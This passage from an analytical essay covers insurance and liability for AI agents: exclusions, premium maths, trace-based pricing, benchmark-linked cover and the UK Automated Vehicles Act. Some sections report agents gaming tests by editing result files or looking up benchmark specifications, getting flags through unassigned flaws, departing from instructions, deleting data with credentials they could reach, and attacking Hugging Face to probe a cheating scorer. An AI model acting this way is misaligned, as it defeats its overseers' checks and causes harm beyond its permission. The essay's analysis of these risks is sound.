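The number of policies that contain these exclusions is harder to determine. Before the ISO forms took effect, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents, included a prediction that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, later found 4,078 state filings of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April.

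Despite that title, the figures count filings, not policies. An insurer may file the same form in dozens of states and attach it to a few of its policies or all of them. In July Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The count also omits insurers in the specialist market that do not file their forms this way, so it could understate how widely such forms have spread in that market.

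Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers, by contrast, are generally clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, and that QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI caused it. But some in the industry are discussing an exclusion for agents that make a costly decision while working as designed. Such an exclusion would leave a large gap in cover, because an agent can depart from its user's instructions without any malfunction that an engineer would recognise.

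Lam argues that without exclusions some insurers would refuse to cover certain businesses at all. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants more precise exclusions and warns of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His concern seems justified for the absolute exclusions, since a company may soon have few claims that don't involve AI. Courts have not yet settled what the new clauses mean.

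### An accident from whose standpoint?

Even a policy with no AI exclusion normally doesn't cover harm the policyholder meant to cause, because otherwise someone could burn down a rival's shop and have the insurer pay for the damage. The standard general liability form covers accidents and excludes injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured".

Suppose the heating agent recorded that it must never let the flat freeze, then disabled the minimum temperature and turned off the heating anyway. The insurer might argue that this was no accident, because the agent knew what it was doing.

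The argument should usually fail because the insured is the management company, not the agent, and the company had set a minimum temperature to prevent a flood. *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018) supports this view. An employee of a construction firm sexually abused a pupil at a school where the firm was working, and she sued the firm for carelessly hiring and supervising him. California's highest court held that his deliberate act could still be an accident from the employer's standpoint. If a human employee's intention does not automatically count as the employer's, there is even less reason to treat an agent's recorded knowledge as the company's.

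The answer depends on what people at the company knew. If a manager told the agent to freeze out a troublesome tenant, the company intended the harm and the exclusion applies. If the agent had already turned off the heating on a dozen freezing nights and the manager had ignored every report, the insurer could argue that the company expected the flood. Courts disagree about whether the insured must actually have expected the harm or whether it is enough that a reasonable insured would have. Under either test, the insurer should have to show much more than that the harm was foreseeable. Negligence claims require foreseeable harm, so excluding all foreseeable harm would leave liability insurance with almost nothing to cover.

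A badly drafted extension could undo this protection. An insurer that wanted to cover agents' mistakes might add "AI agents acting for the policyholder" to the definition of an insured, but that would give the insurer a reason to treat the agent's knowledge as an insured's knowledge. It would be safer to leave agents out of the definition and limit the exclusion to harm that a director, manager or other human intended.

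### Policies written for agents

Insurers have also begun to sell affirmative cover, which explicitly states that it pays for certain AI losses. Claims Journal lists policies from Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL for risks such as false outputs, copyright infringement and models that perform worse than promised. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Cowbell, a cyber insurer for smaller businesses, announced a separate liability policy for American companies whose AI agents act on their behalf. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, describes it as cover for situations that ordinary cyber and general liability policies leave out. Start-ups such as Harbor are also entering the market (Sellers, 2026, *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents*).

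The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a safety standard. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC plans to set requirements for an agent and have independent auditors try to make it fail, leak data or act dangerously. The price of liability cover would then depend on how safe the agent proves to be. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compares this with car insurance, where safer cars can cost less to insure.

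The standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. ElevenLabs, the first voice AI company to earn the certificate with insurance, says in *What is AIUC-1?* that testers put an agent through thousands of simulated attacks and that the controls depend on what the agent can do. The main example of an insurable loss in its announcement of the policy is an agent giving a customer wrong information.

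Fenwick warns that affirmative cover can narrow protection by paying only for listed events. For example, a policy for false or invented outputs might not pay for the Davos sponsorship, because the agent's acceptance contained no false statement and created a real agreement, though one Heyneman did not want. The policy would cover such a case only if its trigger included departures from the user's instructions.

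An insurer has good reason to hesitate over that wording, because a user who regrets a purchase could claim that the agent had no permission to make it, and the policy would then cover changes of mind. To limit such claims, the insurer could require the original instruction, a complete interaction log and notice within a day or two of the purchase, and could make users bear part of every loss.

### A worked premium

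The starting point for any premium is the expected loss, which is the frequency of claims multiplied by their average severity. Suppose an insurer estimates that a software company's coding agent has a 2% chance each year of destroying important data, and that an incident would cost $210,000. The company bears the first $10,000 itself, its deductible, so the insurer would pay $200,000. The expected claim is

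0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000 a year.

An insurer that charged $4,000 would have nothing left for salaries, profit or a bad year, so it adds loadings. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use this formula:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × CVaR95

Here θ is a percentage loading on the expected claim. CVaR95 is the average claim in the worst 5% of outcomes, and λ is how much the insurer charges for each dollar of it. In the example, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 2% in which the insurer pays $200,000 and another 3% in which it pays nothing. The average is $4,000 ÷ 0.05, or $80,000. If θ is 0.3 and λ is 0.05, the premium is

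1.3 × $4,000 + 0.05 × $80,000 = $9,200.

The premium depends heavily on λ. At 0.3, one of the values Xu and colleagues test, the premium would be $29,200, more than seven times the expected claim, and many companies would rather go uninsured.

The policy's limit, the most the insurer will pay, also affects the price. With a limit of $100,000, the insurer's expected claim would fall to $2,000 and the premium to $4,600, but the company would have to pay $110,000 itself after an incident.

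### When everyone uses the same model

If 10,000 companies buy the $9,200 policy, the insurer collects $92 million and expects to pay $40 million. Whether that margin is enough depends on how closely the companies' losses are related. For N similar customers, the variance of the average claim is

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r]

where σ is the standard deviation of one customer's claims, a measure of how far they typically are from their average, and r is the correlation between any two customers' claims. In this example σ is $28,000.

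If losses are independent, r is zero and the standard deviation of the average claim is $28,000 ÷ √10,000, or $280, so the insurer can be fairly sure that its total bill will be within a few million dollars of $40 million. If r is only 0.05, the standard deviation of the average claim rises to about $6,270, and that of the total bill to $62.7 million. Recruiting more customers would barely help, because even with a million customers the standard deviation of the average claim would still be about $6,260.

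Customers who share a model can easily have correlated losses. Lyons describes a badly adjusted vision system that approves a whole run of defective goods, causing thousands of identical claims. A model update could similarly make many agents fail in the same way. Ambiguous instructions are mostly specific to one customer, but a new tendency to work around prohibitions would come from training and could appear in every customer's agent on the same day.

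Xu and colleagues model this as a common shock. In the example, suppose the average claim is $3,000 per customer in an ordinary year, but each year has a 1% chance of a faulty update that raises it to $103,000. The expected claim is still $4,000, since 0.99 × $3,000 + 0.01 × $103,000 = $4,000. However many customers the insurer has, the variance of the average claim cannot fall below

q(1 − q) × (shock average − ordinary average)²

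where q is the chance of the shock. That gives 0.01 × 0.99 × ($100,000)², a standard deviation of about $9,950. In 99 years out of 100, the insurer pays around $30 million and looks extremely profitable. In the other year it owes about $1.03 billion, after collecting $92 million.

An insurer could cap its total payments for any one model failure. If the cap were $100 million and the faulty update harmed 5,150 customers, each would receive about $19,400 towards a $200,000 loss. The insurer could also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but when a reinsurer covers several insurers, all of those insurers' customers may use the same model. Xu and colleagues include a public backstop among the remaining options. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that some insurers are considering exclusions for such failures, which would leave the loss with the customers.

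### Pricing each task from its log

The 2% in the worked premium does not reflect the large differences between customers. An agent that summarises documents cannot cause the same losses as one with access to a bank account, even if both run on the same model. Xu and colleagues therefore propose pricing each episode separately, based on the customer, the task and the trace (the logged sequence of tool calls and messages).

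Their method sorts each step into a category such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores how irreversible the step is, how much it could affect, how uncertain its effects are, when it happens in the task, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. A read-only step creates no claimable loss, whatever its scores. Fixed rules combine these scores with the customer's assets and the policy terms to produce an expected claim. No language model makes the judgment, so a customer or claims adjuster can inspect the assumptions.

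Xu and colleagues tested this on 25,000 simulated episodes and 1,000 real runs by coding agents. In the simulation, a uniform price for all customers of a product differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per episode. Using the traces reduced the error to $569. Under the uniform price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000. In their model, the overcharged customers leave, which makes the remaining pool riskier and raises the price, a process called adverse selection.

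The improvement is less impressive than it looks because there were no real insurance claims to compare with the prices. The researchers calculated the "true" losses using their own rules, which also use the traces, so a price based on the traces is bound to match those losses better than one that isn't. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but does not establish that the dollar amounts are right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their results should be used to compare policies, not to set final prices. On real coding runs, the underlying risk score was only moderately good at predicting failures, scoring 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A less transparent model scored 0.676.

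The results on prevention may be more useful. Accurate pricing did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only determines who pays for them. Stopping a run for review when the expected saving exceeded the cost reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (CVaR95) by 72% on the real runs. This rule protected as well as a panel of AI reviewers but sent 18.8% of episodes for review instead of 51.3%. These savings also depend on the researchers' estimates of losses. In a further test, better information kept the insurer solvent only when it charged heavily for the worst outcomes, which drove customers away.

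The method is limited to agents with a defined role, such as coding or reviewing documents. Xu and colleagues do not think it can price an open-ended agent, because there is no comparable history, so it would probably not suit a request like Heyneman's. None of the five scores records whether the user had asked for the action. A deletion the user requested could look as risky as one the user had forbidden, so an insurer pricing departures would need another measure.

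Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, starts from how much authority a customer has delegated to AI. The scale runs from assistants that only produce text to tools that need approval, agents that act alone, teams of agents, and finally systems that control physical equipment. Zhu argues that underwriters should care less about whether a company uses AI than about what its agents can change and who must approve those changes first. The same model should carry a higher premium when it can make payments than when it drafts emails.

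Zhu's scheme would split the risk among cyber, professional and product liability insurance and dedicated AI cover. It would set a separate overall limit for AI claims and rules for sharing a loss that has several causes. Those rules could spare PocketOS an argument between two insurers that each said the other's policy should pay.

The PocketOS case also shows how hard it is to measure an agent's authority. The company would probably have told an underwriter that its agent was working on a test system, but in practice the agent could do anything allowed by any credential it could reach.

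### Will premiums make deployers more careful?

Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, a short commentary on AIUC's latest fundraising, argues that insurance premiums make companies deploy AI more carefully sooner than any framework document does. The worked example supports part of this. Suppose a confirmation step costs $2,000 a year and halves the chance of an incident from 2% to 1%. If the insurer recognises the improvement, the premium falls from $9,200 to $4,600, so the insured company saves more than twice the cost of the step.

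If the insurer does not recognise the step, insurance makes the company less careful. Without a policy, the step would save the company an average of $2,100 a year, slightly more than it costs. With a policy and a fixed premium, it saves only $100, because the insurer bears all but $10,000 of each loss. Yao warns about this moral hazard. Cover can improve safety only if the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium.

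Insurers have little evidence to do that. An insurer would expect two incidents a year among 100 companies without the confirmation step and one among 100 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 companies in each group, the insurer could learn much more, but many of the companies would have moved to a new model by the time it had collected a year of claims. Cyber insurers faced a similar shortage of evidence and relied on scenarios and expert judgment until claims accumulated. Zhu expects insurers of AI agents to do the same. Audits such as AIUC's can provide evidence sooner, but passing simulated attacks does not show how often an agent will depart from ordinary instructions.

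Exclusions weaken the argument further, because an insurer that refuses to cover agents offers no discount for making them safer. A wealthy company would still have reason to be careful because its own money would be at risk. A small company that could not pay a large judgment would have much less reason, and its victims would lose their best chance of compensation. Trades Coverage found no replacement policy for contractors from insurers licensed in the ordinary way. Cowbell's policy suggests the market may be starting to respond, at least for smaller businesses.

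In the meantime, insurers can do more through conditions of cover, which don't require years of claims data. They can require that a person approve deletions, that backups be kept where the agent cannot reach them, and that the customer list every credential available to the agent. Any of these might have prevented the PocketOS deletion or made it much less serious. Hopkins suggests that underwriters ask applicants who checks an AI system's output, how they train its users and how their contracts divide the risk. These questions are reasonable, but none would have uncovered the credential the agent used at PocketOS.

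## Does a clear rule hold up better than a benchmark score?

A company that sells AI purchasing agents can promise a bakery chain that it will pay when an agent departs from its instructions. This is a clear rule because it establishes in advance who is responsible, regardless of the agent's test scores. The company could instead promise to pay only if the agent scores below an agreed level on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), or if it is right less often than agreed in daily use.

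These promises cover different losses. Suppose the agent places 2,000 orders a year, and under the score promise the vendor pays for wrong orders only if fewer than 95% of the year's orders are right. One year 40 orders are wrong, including a $100,000 order that the manager had expressly forbidden. The agent scores 98%, so the vendor owes $100,000 under the rule and nothing under the score promise. The next year the agent misreads suppliers' units on 200 orders, and each mistake costs $300. Its score falls to 90%, so the vendor owes $60,000 under the score promise. It owes nothing under the rule, because these were capability failures in which the agent was trying to place the right orders.

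### Insurance that pays on a score

In May 2025 a start-up called Armilla launched a policy of this type, backed by several insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays legal fees and damages when an AI tool underperforms and somebody sues. According to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times report that Armilla republished, the policy pays only if the insurer judges that the AI has performed below initial expectations, so one mistake is not enough. For example, a chatbot that used to give correct information 95% of the time might now do so only 85%. Part of the appeal is that ordinary technology policies may offer very little cover for AI. A broker told the newspaper that a policy covering $5 million of losses might limit those involving AI to $25,000.

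Armilla said its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss in *Moffatt* if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. But the tribunal considered only what the chatbot told one passenger. If the chatbot had answered every other question correctly that year, the airline would still have owed Moffatt C$650.88 and would probably have collected nothing from the insurer. GARP, an association of risk managers, quotes an adviser who says the policy pays if a chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters and causes financial loss". That trigger is much closer to a departure from instructions, so a buyer would need to check which description matches the policy's wording.

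Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that Munich Re now works with Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, to offer up to €15 million of cover to companies that guarantee their models' accuracy. A guarantee might require a property valuation model to come within 10% of the final sale price, a quality-control system to catch 95% of defects, or a fraud detector to identify 98% of fraudulent transactions. The insurers also need past data comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

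Tasks like these suit a score because the system does the same thing thousands of times and someone eventually learns the right answer, for example when the house sells. An agent that negotiates its user's way into a conference has no comparable record. Munich Re's Michael Berger told Emerj, an AI research and media company, that the reinsurer cannot guarantee a model's performance outside the uses agreed in advance.

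Munich Re also advertises cover that a single failure can trigger. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a vendor that guarantees its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, with a payout if the model misses one. A 100% threshold is effectively a rule that the vendor answers for each failure. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a bank that replaces its property valuers with its own AI. The policy pays for a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This test resembles the human standard in Rhode Island's bill, and somebody must decide after the loss what a competent valuer would have done.

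### Tests wear out

A benchmark score is useful only while the test still measures what it was meant to. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects that developers widely cited when releasing new models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that the problems or their solutions had appeared in models' training data.

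Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. These faulty problems made up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem properly might have scored only about 84%. If a contract had made the vendor liable when its system scored below 85%, an excellent system could have failed while a worse one that had memorised the expected answers passed.

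The same model can also score differently depending on who runs the test and when. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It uses only 484 of the 500 problems, and in February 2026 it significantly upgraded the software models use to attempt them.

Progress on the benchmark had also slowed. OpenAI noted that scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before its post, and that it was unclear whether the remaining problems were too hard for the models or faulty. A vendor whose agent missed a threshold could have blamed the test, and the buyer would have had trouble proving otherwise without an audit like OpenAI's.

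Because a buyer may have years to sue, the parties could easily end up arguing over a benchmark that nobody runs any more. A promise to pay for departures from instructions avoids this problem because its meaning stays the same throughout the contract.

### What a good average can hide

Even a sound test can make an agent look more dependable than it is. Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks five times. It gets 86 tasks right on every try and the other 14 on four tries out of five. Its average score is about 97%, but a user who needs a task done correctly every time can rely on it for only 86 of the 100.

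An agent that gets each order right 97% of the time has only a 54% chance of getting through a month of 20 orders without a mistake, if its errors are independent. A benchmark score usually counts every error equally, although one might cost $3 and another $100,000. Xu and colleagues point out that a pass or fail result does not record the value of the assets at risk or the size of the worst losses. Zhu adds that accuracy is too narrow a basis for insurance because outsiders may manipulate an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

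A more awkward problem is that an agent can succeed at a task by departing from its instructions. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark for hacking skills, was designed to account for this. An agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to capture a "flag", a secret it should not be able to reach. The evaluation first checks that the agent has the flag. An AI judge then reads the record of the agent's work to decide whether it used the assigned flaw or took an unrelated shortcut.

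Checking which flaw the agent used makes a large difference to the score. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 through a flaw other than the assigned one. A benchmark that counted only flags would have treated all 210 as successes. The 90 were departures if the agent's instructions required it to use the assigned flaw, but not if they allowed it to get the flag by any means. A buyer who sees only a success rate cannot tell whether the agent departed from its instructions.

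### A thousand clean tests

Testers could count departures directly by giving an agent tasks with clear prohibitions and checking whether it breaks any. But departures may be rare, and a test has to be very large to rule out a rare event.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a departure. If the true chance of a departure on each task is *p*, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean result is

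(1 − *p*)^1,000

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the testers can say, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the departure rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit. A rate of 0.3% would still allow 3,000 departures in a million actions. The testers would need about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million.

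An agent that departs from its instructions once in 100,000 tasks would pass the 1,000-task test 99% of the time. If customers gave it ten million tasks a year, it would depart from them about 100 times. Most of these departures might be trivial, but a vendor whose agent had passed the test could still face several very expensive claims.

The calculation also assumes that the test resembles ordinary use. Even three million clean results would be less reassuring if the agent behaved better when it suspected a test, or if the test never gave it a reason to break a rule.

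### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply the idea to schools, hospitals and software.

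A high score is decent evidence of a good agent before anyone's money depends on it. Afterwards, the vendor has a reason to raise the score as cheaply as possible. Suppose an agent scores 93% and the vendor must pay damages if the score is below 95%. Making the agent more reliable would cost $1 million, and training it on problems very similar to the test would cost $50,000. If either would raise the score to 95%, the contract rewards them equally. If the contract uses results from daily work instead, the vendor could have the agent decline difficult orders, which would improve its average and leave the bakery to place those orders itself.

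Agents can game a test too. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) warns that breaking a test environment may be easier than solving the task inside it. It cites agents that worked out they were being tested and searched online for the benchmark's specification, and an audit in which agents could change their own results by altering files.

The Hugging Face intrusion is an extreme example. Voss reports that OpenAI was running *ExploitGym* at the time, and the agents attacked mainly to learn about a scorer that they feared would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's test did not include this check, but the benchmark's published design does.

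Vendors can also game a liability rule. A vendor that must pay for departures might keep fewer logs, argue that every instruction was ambiguous, or make the agent ask permission for everything, so that a tired user approves a bad purchase along with the good ones. But the rule ties payment to the loss, so a vendor cannot avoid paying by performing well on some other measure. If the logs are kept and the contract says what a valid approval requires, preventing departures may be the vendor's cheapest way to avoid paying for them.

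### What scores do better

A rule about who pays takes effect after somebody has suffered a loss. If a heating agent departs from its instructions and a flat floods as a result, the owner would rather the agent had failed a test and never gone on sale. She would also get nothing from a vendor that had promised to pay for every departure and then gone bankrupt. A test can keep a bad agent off the market whether or not its vendor could pay for the damage.

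Insurers can also use scores to set premiums. Munich Re says that a model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium. An insurer would struggle to price a promise to pay for departures without some estimate of how often they occur. It would at least know from the promise whose losses to estimate, and Zhu argues that a clear allocation of liability would help insurers for this reason.

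A good score can also spare the parties a lawsuit. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its fraud detector will catch 98% of frauds, and it catches 970 out of 1,000, ten short of the target. If the policy pays $2,000 for each fraud below the target, the customer receives $20,000 without anyone having to decide what an instruction meant or whether the vendor was careless. Munich Re says its cover does not require anyone to be legally liable. In the earlier spoiled flour example, by contrast, $76,000 depended on whether the log proved a knowing departure or only a capability failure.

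Test results can help a claimant even when no contract mentions them, because they are evidence of what a developer knew. Voss reports that *ExploitGym* also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal safety filters on. The filters stopped the agent before its first tool call in 88.2% of runs, and none of its exploit attempts succeeded. OpenAI then ran its July evaluation with reduced safeguards. Testing a model that way can be legitimate, but anyone suing the company for negligence could use *ExploitGym*'s May figures to argue that it knew how much protection it was removing.

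### Rules, standards and the meaning of "departure"

In "Rules versus Standards" (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, but "Do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard, because a judge must later decide whether 60 was excessive on that road in that weather.

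By this definition, the reasonable meaning of an instruction is a standard. Before the Davos negotiation, nobody had decided how much an agent could spend on a speaking slot its user had asked for. So "the vendor answers for departures" is less clear than it first appears, because a court must still decide what counts as a departure.

| Arrangement | Who answers | What makes them pay |
|---|---|---|
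| The vendor pays for departures | Settled in advance | Settled afterwards, from the instruction and the log |
| The vendor pays for any order above $20,000 that nobody approved | Settled in advance | Settled in advance |
| The vendor pays if fewer than 95% of valuations come within 10% of the sale price | Settled in advance | Settled in advance, if the contract fixes which valuations count |
| Ordinary negligence law | Settled afterwards | Settled afterwards |

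Knowing who is responsible for a departure is useful even when it is unclear what counts as one. The vendor can buy insurance and raise its price before anything goes wrong, and the injured buyer does not have to sue three companies to find out which one was at fault. But disputes can still be expensive, because a vendor that accepts responsibility for departures can spend two years denying that one occurred.

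Parties can use Kaplow's economic argument to decide when to be more specific. Writing a rule costs money once, while applying a standard costs money in every dispute. Suppose a detailed schedule of spending limits costs $20,000 to write and reduces the cost of each dispute from $15,000 to $1,000. The schedule is worth writing if the parties expect at least two disputes. They should therefore write rules for common events, such as orders above a certain size, and leave a standard to deal with unusual events that no schedule would have listed, such as a conference sponsorship or an attack on a tenant through the thermostat.

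Scores can also require later judgment, because some look like rules but rest partly on standards. Arithmetic settles whether a valuation came within 10% of the sale price, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was "correct". Under Armilla's policy, the insurer judges whether the AI fell below expectations. In *ExploitGym*, an AI judge decides whether a success counts.

### Self-driving cars in Britain

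Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* combines a clear rule about responsibility with a safety test. The government may authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally" without a person watching the road and ready to intervene. A car drives safely if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Each authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car meets the test, such as on motorways but not city streets.

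Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or other body with general responsibility for making sure the car keeps meeting the test. The entity must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing. A public register names it, so nobody has to work out after a crash which firm in the supply chain had this responsibility.

Under the Act, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person commits no offence for how it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as unpaid tolls. This immunity generally ends if the car has issued a request for the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. Users also lose it if they deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

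This immunity applies to criminal offences, not compensation. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by the law firm CMS, explains that insurers will meet other road users' claims under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The 2024 Act adds "redress notices", which let the government require a regulated company to put things right if it has broken a regulatory requirement and road users have suffered as a result.

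Most of this is not yet in force. The Act became law on May 20, 2024, but Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported in July that much of it still depended on further regulations. The permit scheme for automated passenger services began on May 15, 2026, and restrictions on marketing cars as "self-driving" start on January 7, 2027. CMS expects full implementation, including the authorisation of vehicles, in the second half of 2027. The government cannot authorise any car under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The transport minister Simon Lightwood plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

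The Act says that the principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft in June 2026. It considered adding a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that too few self-driving cars are on British roads to produce statistically significant results soon. It would also be hard to choose a fair benchmark, because safety varies between types of road and the collision records are incomplete. Collision figures also arrive only after the cars are in use, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

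The statistics support the government's position. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that a new system's rate was lower, its cars would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death. The consultation cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, that covers 56.7 million miles, less than a tenth of that distance. Waymo could still report 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, because those crashes are much more common than deaths. Crash statistics can therefore be useful for frequent events once a large fleet exists, but they are a poor way to decide whether to allow the first cars on the road.

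The draft instead describes behaviour that an examiner can look for, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and driving predictably. Its ten principles partly define the "careful and competent" standard before anyone is hurt. The government also proposes to use the principles after authorisation, when monitoring the cars and deciding whether to investigate or penalise a company.

In the British scheme, a car must pass a safety test before it may drive itself, but a rule makes the company responsible for what the car does afterwards. A single traffic infraction gives the government grounds to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, however well the car performed beforehand. This differs from a contract under which the vendor pays only if the average falls below 95%.

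### Could AI agents work the same way?

A similar scheme could authorise an AI agent for a defined job, such as buying ingredients, after testers had tried to make it exceed its limits. A named company with enough money or insurance would then answer for any departure from instructions while the agent worked unattended. Responsibility would shift to a user who disabled a safeguard, much as a driver who tampers with a car loses immunity.

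Under the Act, a car that asks its user to take over must give them enough time, and must deal safely with a user who does not respond. An agent that needs approval could follow the same principle. Heyneman was asleep when his agent accepted the sponsorship. Leaving the offer open until morning would have been the equivalent of pulling over safely.

But cars are easier to test than agents, because the same traffic laws apply to every driver in Britain and an examiner can decide in advance what counts as an infraction. An agent's limits come mostly from what its user typed that day. A sponsorship that departed from Heyneman's instructions might have been a routine purchase for a bank, and no examiner could have known which user the agent would be working for.
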